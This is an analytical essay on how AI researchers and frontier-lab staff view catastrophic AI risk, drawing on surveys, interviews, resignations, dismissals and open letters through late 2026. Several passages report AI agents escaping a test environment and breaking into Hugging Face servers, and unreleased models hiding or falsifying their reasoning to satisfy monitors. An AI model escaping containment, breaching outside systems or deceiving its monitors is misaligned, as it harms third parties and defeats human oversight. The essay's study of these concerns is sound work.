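One problem with this reconciliation is that a 5% chance of everyone alive dying amounts to more than 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who meant that number literally and ranked worries by expected deaths would write "extinction" every time. Most people don't rank their worries that way, and tend to fear what is close and likely. AI Impacts also concluded from respondents' written comments that some had something milder in mind. Still, the UCL answers make it less plausible that half the field has a considered belief in a 5% chance of extinction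 and thinks about it often.

### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI and AI researchers are more "normal" than the public debate suggests. They borrow the word from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually and under human control.

Much of the UCL survey fits this view. Researchers shared the British public's concerns about disinformation, data use and cybercrime. Two thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and most thought the technology industry had too much say over research priorities. The AI Impacts data also offer some support. Of the researchers Grace and colleagues asked in 2023, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the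 research.

The UCL team also found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. According to Tech Brew, 54% saw more benefits, 33% saw roughly equal benefits and risks, and 9% saw more risks. "Roughly equal" is ambiguous, because it could describe the view of a researcher who expects AI to cure most cancers but fears it will escape human control, or of one who expects very little benefit or harm from AI.

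Separate questions about benefits and risks can tell those two people apart. In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) put such questions to 2,352 scientists at American institutions in March and April 2022. The scientists rated how likely AI was to bring benefits such as better health and harms such as lost jobs. Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group scientists with similar patterns of answers.

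In the version of the study that Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published in 2025, the largest group of scientists (40.9%) thought both the benefits and the harms likely. Only 6% in the original dissertation leaned towards indifference, giving both low ratings. If UCL's respondents were similar, many of the 87% also see serious risks. But Bao's list of harms covered problems such as inequality, concentrated power and threats to personal liberty, and didn't include extinction or loss of control, so we can't tell how many of the ambivalent scientists feared a catastrophe. The fieldwork also took place before ChatGPT came out.

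In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, which is harder to fit with the idea of AI as a normal technology. The survey did not define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had a fairly modest system in mind. Even so, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Some of the disagreement about danger probably comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Oddly, the researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much keener to develop AI as quickly as possible.

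The UCL fieldwork took place before AI came to write most of Anthropic's code, and a researcher who saw AI as a faulty assistant in mid-2024 may have since changed their mind.

Newer surveys are mixed on whether that has happened. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The doubling exaggerates the change, because 47% of respondents had already given at least 10% in 2023.

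The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most thought the major dangers lay in how people use AI, much as UCL's respondents had two years earlier. Yet 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll is far too small to establish a trend, but it suggests that repeating the UCL question today could again find few people who put extinction first, even if far more now take it seriously, because fraud and cyberattacks have also become more pressing.

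The UCL survey supports the claim that researchers allowed to name only one worry usually name something people will do with AI. Showing that they also regard AI as a normal technology would require asking how likely they think AI is to escape human control, and the UCL paper reports no such question.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Researchers who think a catastrophe is unlikely may have considered the arguments and rejected them, or never heard them. Field tried to find out which. Of his 111 respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

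Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the theory that an AI system with almost any goal would also try to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the goal otherwise. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. For each idea, around 60% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who said they knew it at least fairly well. About 37% knew at least a little about it.

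Only 15% of respondents familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

The fourth idea on Field's list, "coherent extrapolated volition", supports the rival explanation that worried people seek out the literature. It is a 2004 proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Few people come across the phrase without seeking out writing by those who worry about superintelligence, so knowing it may reflect belonging to that community as much as expertise.

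The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The few safety researchers in the sample knew the ideas well and could have produced much of that correlation by themselves.

Field tested whether reading warnings makes people more concerned by giving each respondent one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the *WIRED* article.

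If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, reading a passage might be expected to change some people's views. But a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor substitute for knowing a field, and only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per passage, so only a large effect would be likely to show up. The AI Impacts results don't distinguish between the two explanations either, since both predict the higher estimates from respondents who had thought more about the subject.

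The most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less than the others about standard machine-learning methods. Sceptics could also use his reasoning to argue that these people's fear might come from not understanding how the systems work.

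## What staff at the frontier companies say

The people who train the largest AI models can't easily be accused of not understanding how such systems work, so their opinions could show whether people who work closely with AI still fear it. But nobody appears to have published a representative survey of frontier staff. The evidence consists of one set of interviews, a report for the US government, news articles that rely mostly on unnamed employees, and posts by people who chose to speak in public.

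The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, is anonymously surveying employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about raising concerns at work, including what would stop them and how their company would respond. AIWI plans to publish a report but doesn't seem to have released any results. The results will probably show more about whether worried staff can speak than about how many are worried. They will also come from volunteers whom AIWI can't easily verify as employees. AIWI advertises that it collects no metadata, but it hopes to catch impostors partly by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey.

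So far, AIWI has published individual stories. Its *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* covers six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports, from frontier companies and other big technology companies. Such cases can show how speaking up harmed people, but not how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

### The 25 interviews

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025 with 25 people: 11 current and former frontier researchers, nine academics and five others. They found seven interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on subjects like self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. To avoid hearing only from like-minded people, they asked interviewees to suggest others who might disagree with them.

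Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer first asked how AI might speed up AI research, then what companies would do with such systems, and only then about the risks.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other danger. One frontier researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry". In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. Six people warned that whoever automated research first would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, and six feared that humans, including AI researchers, would lose their jobs or become irrelevant.

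The method made a high number of worried interviewees likely, because Field and colleagues sought out people interested in self-improving AI and asked how worried they were after discussing intelligence explosions with them for much of the interview. Only 11 of the 20 interviewees had worked at a frontier company. Field alone developed the categories for what people said, and Anthropic's AI model Claude sorted the transcripts for some of the counts. Nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

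One of the counts is inconsistent. In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research skills increasingly to themselves. In the body of the paper, only 20 people gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. Even with all the mixed answers, the ten become only 16, not 17. Keeping such models internal was the most common expectation, but perhaps not that of a majority.

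Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competition. A public model would speed up rivals' research too, and scarce computing power might be worth more to a company's own researchers than to its customers. Those who expected a release thought companies would need the revenue. A startup founder said the companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year", which is hard to do without selling access to their models.

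Company and academic researchers also disagreed about how close automated research is. Frontier staff mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that current models could produce an idea that changes a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

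All the frontier staff said they regularly discussed the subject at work, and one was impressed that company leaders raised the dangers themselves. The doctoral student thought most AI researchers never considered the problem. Regular discussion exposes people to objections, but it may also lead colleagues to reinforce each other's fears.

Some frontier staff were calmer. One expected gradual, visible change rather than somebody suddenly getting self-improvement to work. Another thought that AI might automate AI research and that this could turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case an early ban would have sacrificed useful progress. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, at least two of them with current or former frontier staff, since only 14 of the 25 interviewees came from elsewhere. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could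 recursively improve itself, though.

### Private warnings in 2024

Staff at frontier companies had earlier expressed more specific fears about their own employers to Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department commissioned to report on the national security risks of AI. Gladstone's team spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and published the report in March 2024.

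*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports concerns among some staff at frontier AI companies. One employee thought that their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain an AGI, even though it expected to build one soon. Many technical staff privately doubted that their company could stop a skilled attacker from stealing its models. Someone with direct knowledge of one company's practices believed that it was adjusting models to pass safety tests.

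Gladstone named neither the employees nor their companies, so outsiders could not check these claims. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described the project as a "clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who were not convinced that their company would avoid a catastrophe. Employees without such concerns had less reason to get in touch. Still, the fear about containment gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

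### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The Hugging Face attack alarmed many frontier staff, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts received more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

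*Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon criticised both of his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were stuck in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Other employees soon posted their own views. Nolan, The Irish Times, Common Dreams and the blogger thezvi (in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*) quoted these six, who all worked at a frontier company when they posted.

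| Name | Work | What they said | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Mikita Balesni | Safety researcher, OpenAI | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans | None |
| Samuel Marks | Head of Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team | AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and senior staff are more concerned | None |
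| Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind employee | Worried that AI "will kill us all" | None |
| Julie Steele | Safety researcher, OpenAI | AI companies need to slow down | None |
| Jason Wolfe | Researcher, OpenAI | AI could go badly in several ways, and no single company or country can solve the problem | None |

Only Hubinger and Balesni gave a probability, and only Hubinger gave a time limit, which was ten years. He wrote that Coxon was correct, but ten years is more than twice the time that was left in the decade. He thought the risk from present models was low. He feared superintelligence, and wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align it.

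Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying within ten years at 10% or more. Nolan describes this as close to the 10% that AI Impacts found when it asked about humans losing control of AI, but that question had no time limit and also covered disempowerment.

If Marks is right that senior employees worry more, inexperience can't explain the worry. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so its early employees, who are now senior, may have already been worried when they joined, which could also explain the pattern there.

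Four of the six work on AI safety, a job that appeals to people who already think AI is dangerous. Coxon's testimony may be more informative because his research was on how to train models instead.

### Group chats and a staff coalition

In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, New York Times reporters Isaac and Conger quote messages from a chat among Anthropic employees. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote about Coxon's comments. Such messages are harder to dismiss than interviews because the employees were writing to colleagues, not to a reporter.

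The longer version of the article in The Irish Times draws on accounts from a dozen employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Nine people told the reporters that staff had met after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do. Six said that workers were now urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

A dozen people are a tiny fraction of frontier company staff. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" at that point made up 8–10% of all frontier company staff, which would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

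On 10 September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to win stronger safeguards and to help employees act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin encouraged people considering resigning to think about the leverage they would have if they stayed.

By November some organisers were considering trade union methods. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* explains that US law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even if they have no formal union. Some safety demands would qualify, such as protection for whistleblowers or more staff for safety teams. Opposition to automated AI research might also qualify, because that research threatens the researchers' jobs. Employees who went on strike over a danger unrelated to the workplace would lose this protection, but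 a company might still hesitate to fire dozens of researchers who would be hard to replace.

### Models that staff would not release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen sources described the debate and said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors.

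Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees felt that executives didn't grasp how severe the risks were. A year earlier, a researcher at a frontier company had been impressed by his leaders, but he may not be one of these employees or work at the same company, so the contrast doesn't prove that staff have lost trust in their leaders.

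Some of Field's interviewees had predicted that companies would keep their best models to themselves, mainly to stay ahead of rivals. Mills' sources gave a different reason, that the companies could not make the models safe enough to release. A company can have both reasons, and a model it keeps internal can still escape. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could delay releases.

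Mills does not say how many people "many employees" refers to, and some of the sources for the debate over future models worked outside the two companies. An employee can also oppose a release without expecting human extinction, for example because the model would help criminals break into hospitals.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Coverage of these events quoted few, if any, frontier employees who thought that Coxon was wrong. Such people probably exist, but an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to contact a reporter, and an employee who isn't worried makes a weak news story. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) notes that not all AI researchers share Coxon's concerns, and his complaint about OpenAI implies that many of his former colleagues were less worried than he was. Executives at both companies have argued,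 according to Nolan, that more capable models usually follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't.

A small difference in willingness to speak can have a large effect on which views reporters hear. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people and 200 of them are seriously worried. If one in 20 of the worried staff talk to reporters, and one in 100 of the others do, reporters hear from ten worried people and eight others, so more than half of the people they hear from belong to a group that makes up a fifth of the staff.

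If contracts and fear of dismissal silence half of those ten, five of the remaining 13 speakers, or 38%, are worried. That is still nearly twice the true share. The sample would match the true share only if eight of the ten kept quiet. So news reports don't necessarily understate how common worry is just because some worried employees keep quiet.

When worried employees resign, the remaining staff become calmer on average, but those who left can speak more freely. Reporters could therefore hear more alarm even as concern among current staff falls.

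Staff still face pressure to keep quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former workers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* lists their four requests: no retaliation, an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, a culture of open criticism, and no agreements that stop employees from speaking about risks.

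A few weeks earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the policy, and OpenAI has since removed it, according to The Information.

Google DeepMind still has similar agreements, according to a Washington Post report summarised in the Bulgarian article *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*. To get their jobs, many staff at its London laboratory signed a broad promise not to disparage the company. Dozens joined a discussion about the promise, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. It is unclear whether Google could enforce it in court or would ever try, but one employee said it was meant to intimidate people.

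Ordinary employment terms can have the same effect. Most OpenAI employees work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without showing a good reason, and dismissal could cost them large future payouts. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also points out that OpenAI's channel for internal complaints runs through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against the same complaints. When AIWI launched its 2025 campaign *Call on AI companies*, five of the six companies it targeted did not publish their whistleblowing policies. One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

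*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a 2025 brief from Whistleblowing International Network, describes staff who had no dedicated legal protection and had to rely on a patchwork of state laws or present their concern as a matter for the financial regulator. Harris told Perrigo that many of Gladstone's contacts stayed quiet because they expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they went public.

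Staff have some power too. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are afraid employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. This power is probably strongest for well-known researchers and weaker for a recruiter or junior engineer with the same concerns.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report on the attack in late August.

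Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three fired researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

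OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account on 9 October. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in their letter. They said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement, which does not specify what the breach was. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private.

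Both sides agree that the researchers' handling of information was at issue, but an outsider can't tell whose account is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding its evidence, and the researchers may not have told the whole story. thezvi notes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because the company had dismissed critics before and given vague or disputed reasons.

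The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees don't know what the three did and so can't be sure how to avoid being dismissed too. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also asked it to keep its promise to let independent safety assessors work inside the company, and to make sure humans can still monitor its models. OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

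Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. According to thezvi, people still at OpenAI did not comment publicly on the case afterward. Seven weeks after the dismissal, when Mills published, insiders were still talking to reporters, but anonymously. Before the dismissals, most of the employees who spoke to the New York Times had also done so anonymously.

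## Open letters from 2023 to the July 2026 statement on pacing

Most of the frontier staff who spoke to reporters in September 2026 did so anonymously, but 867 people signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name on its first day in July. Although an open letter can gather far more people than a reporter can interview, everyone who signs has to accept the same words, and people who share a fear often disagree about how to respond. Organisers therefore have to trade the strength of a letter's demands against the number of people in the industry who will sign it.

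| Letter | What signatories asked for | Prominent signatories | Who stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Daniela Amodei |
| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Altman, Hassabis, Daniela Amodei | Musk, Wozniak, everyone at Meta |
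| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates | Heads of the frontier companies |
| July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Altman and Hassabis, at least in the first days |

### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to Longterm Wiki, the letter also asked that the pause be public and verifiable, that companies use the time to write safety protocols with independent experts, and that governments force companies to stop if they did not do so voluntarily. More than 33,000 people signed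 the letter.

Altman did not sign. Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that he complained the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also had more to lose than most signatories, since the threshold was his own company's best model. Geoffrey Hinton, who did not sign either, still worked at Google and was avoiding criticism of any company. The letter also had many terms that people could disagree with. Someone who wanted a pause, but thought nobody yet knew how to write protocols that would make systems above that threshold safe, would have had to endorse a plan that relied on such protocols.

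Two months later the Center for AI Safety kept its statement to 22 words. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained that the message can get lost in a longer text and that "people might object to small details". This time Altman signed, along with Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Hinton, who had left Google by then. The company leaders probably already thought in March that the risk of extinction deserved attention but did not want the pause, since it is unlikely that so many of them first became worried between March and May. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted them, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

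Musk and Wozniak did not sign in May, although they had signed the much more demanding letter in March. Their absence therefore probably doesn't mean that they thought the danger was small. Nobody from Meta signed. Some critics outside the companies rejected the subject itself. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

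The October 2025 letter, also from the Future of Life Institute, went much further than a six-month pause and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had endorsed it by the time the Center for AI Safety wrote about it, including religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. None of the prominent signatories the Center named ran a frontier company. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, later wrote that the industry has "the explicit goal of building things smarter than humans". A chief executive who signed would have been asking governments to forbid that goal.

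Russell, a computer scientist, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. For a company hoping to build superintelligence within a few years, though, it would have had much the same effect as a ban.

The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the letter gave no details of how a moratorium would work and that one would be hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Nine months later Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed "Pacing the Frontier". He wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. This was consistent with his earlier objection,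 because the July statement called for the kind of plan he had found missing from the letter.

### The July text, clause by clause

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language. The text is about 150 words long, and nearly every clause makes it easier to sign.

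The statement's opening sentence says that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that this isn't guaranteed. It doesn't describe the alternative. The next sentence says the leading companies "believe they could be close to" automating AI research. A signatory who expects that to take another ten years can still accept the sentence, because it only describes what the companies believe.

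The signatories then say that they themselves see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This warning about losing control gives no probability or date and does not mention extinction, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both sign.

According to the second paragraph, society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Both "may" and "option" are hedges, so even someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary can agree.

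The statement says that companies and countries are each under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios took this to mean that no single company can risk slowing down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) went further and said the signatories had admitted that no company or country will do so. But a company can resist pressure if it accepts the consequences. The signatories also say that the world lacks tools to pace "frontier-wide progress". One company that stops training slows only itself, so a signatory could want their employer to slow down alone and still believe that those tools are missing.

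The signatories end the statement by asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask it to use the tools, lead the effort or restrict anybody. They describe the effort as building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi sees this description as a pitch to the White House, which might find it easier to extend a policy than to start one.

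The text does not define the tools, as the policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out. He added that it lacks the kind of evidence that would persuade lawmakers. He would start by improving the government's ability to monitor AI development and its enforcement of limits on chip exports. thezvi also mentions research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It found that anyone with enough information about how a model ran can reproduce its internal calculations exactly. An inspector might use this to rerun a sample of a company's computations and check them against what the company reported.

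The July 2026 statement does not ask for a slowdown now, but some coverage gave that impression. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) opened by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". That goes too far the other way, because some of the signatories' published comments come close to asking for one.

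OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, though OpenAI's post put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort*. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, Gold reports. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A senior employee's signature therefore does not reliably show what the company will do.

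### Who signed, and what share of the staff

Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of the first-day list, including the 267 who withheld their names, 47% worked at Anthropic. Only 18 worked outside the four most common employers, at companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon.

The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). A slightly later count in El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo* shows that OpenAI and Meta accounted for a larger share of the early growth than of the original list. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, made his own count for each company on the first evening and divided it by the number of LinkedIn users who listed that company as their employer.

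| Company | First-day list | Trask's count | LinkedIn headcount | Trask's share | El Patagónico's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 550 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 369 |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 202 |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | 73 |

Trask's numerators are rough because he got them by searching the web page for each company's name, so an entry that reads "Google DeepMind, Google" would count twice. This hardly matters, since using the first-day list instead would lower Google's share only from 1.95% to 1.87%.

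The headcounts are a bigger problem, because people write their own LinkedIn profiles and some don't update them when they leave a company. Contractors may list a client as their employer, and security-conscious researchers may have no profile. If a third of the 10,473 people counted at OpenAI did not work there, its share would be 5.0% instead of 3.3%.

The 1.9% figure for Google counts signatories from across the company, including a security executive at its cloud business. But the LinkedIn headcount used to calculate it seems to cover only Google DeepMind, a small part of Google. The share of Google DeepMind's own staff who signed was therefore probably below 1.9%, and the share of all Google employees was far lower.

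Anthropic's lead is harder to attribute to errors in the headcounts. OpenAI would need to have about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of its LinkedIn headcount, for its share to match Anthropic's if Anthropic's figure stayed the same. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about automated research, but it was also an easier place to sign. The company had published its own research on the subject in June, and five of its seven co-founders signed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Dario Amodei's name was missing from the earliest version of the list but appeared later that day.

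Only one of Google DeepMind's three co-founders had signed by then, probably Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* lists him among the signatories. The names thezvi gives for OpenAI include its chief scientist and chief research officer, but not Altman.

By Trask's figures, 4.2% of employees across the three companies signed. Jasmine Wang later guessed 8–10%, for 1,386 signatories, but her share is higher mostly because she used a smaller workforce figure. With Trask's workforce total, 1,386 signatories would be only about 5%.

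Some of the other 95% may have supported the statement without signing it. If 60% of staff support it, 35% of those supporters hear about it on the first day, and 20% of those who hear are willing to sign, the list contains 4.2% of staff. The list also contains 4.2% of staff if only 14% support the statement, but 60% of supporters hear about it and half of those who hear sign. The list alone can't show which case is closer to the truth.

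The same caution applies to companies with no signatories. El Patagónico found none from SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, but Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 and responded favourably when Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026. His employees may not have heard of the statement, or may have thought it unwise to sign.

Supporters have read too much into the list too. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed, was glad that "this is consensus across labs". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, also spoke of a strong consensus. The list is good evidence of agreement among well-known researchers, who signed at a much higher rate than other staff. But only 4% of the workforce as a whole signed, and that share can't establish a consensus or rule one out.

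### What the signatories wrote

On the first day, 70 signatories (about 6%) added a personal comment, which akrolsmir also copied. People with strong views are more likely to comment, so the comments show the range of opinion better than they show how common each opinion was. Some, such as "Seat belts and speed limits save lives" from Teddy Lee of Anthropic, are too general to sort.

Several people wanted a slowdown soon. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down". David Clyde works at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He feared every path he could see that lacked "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

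Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". That is too strong, since a slowdown would also delay any good AI does. Other signatories cared a great deal about those benefits. One, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, promised to fight a permanent pause because AI could help end disease.

Many commenters wanted only the option to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but called being able to slow down "a no-brainer". Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing "could do more harm than good" if done carelessly. He signed because he wanted any attempt to follow a researched plan rather than be a sudden reaction in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and thought it might never be necessary. She wanted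 any decision to be based on measured risks, since arbitrary thresholds could miss the real danger and hold back useful work.

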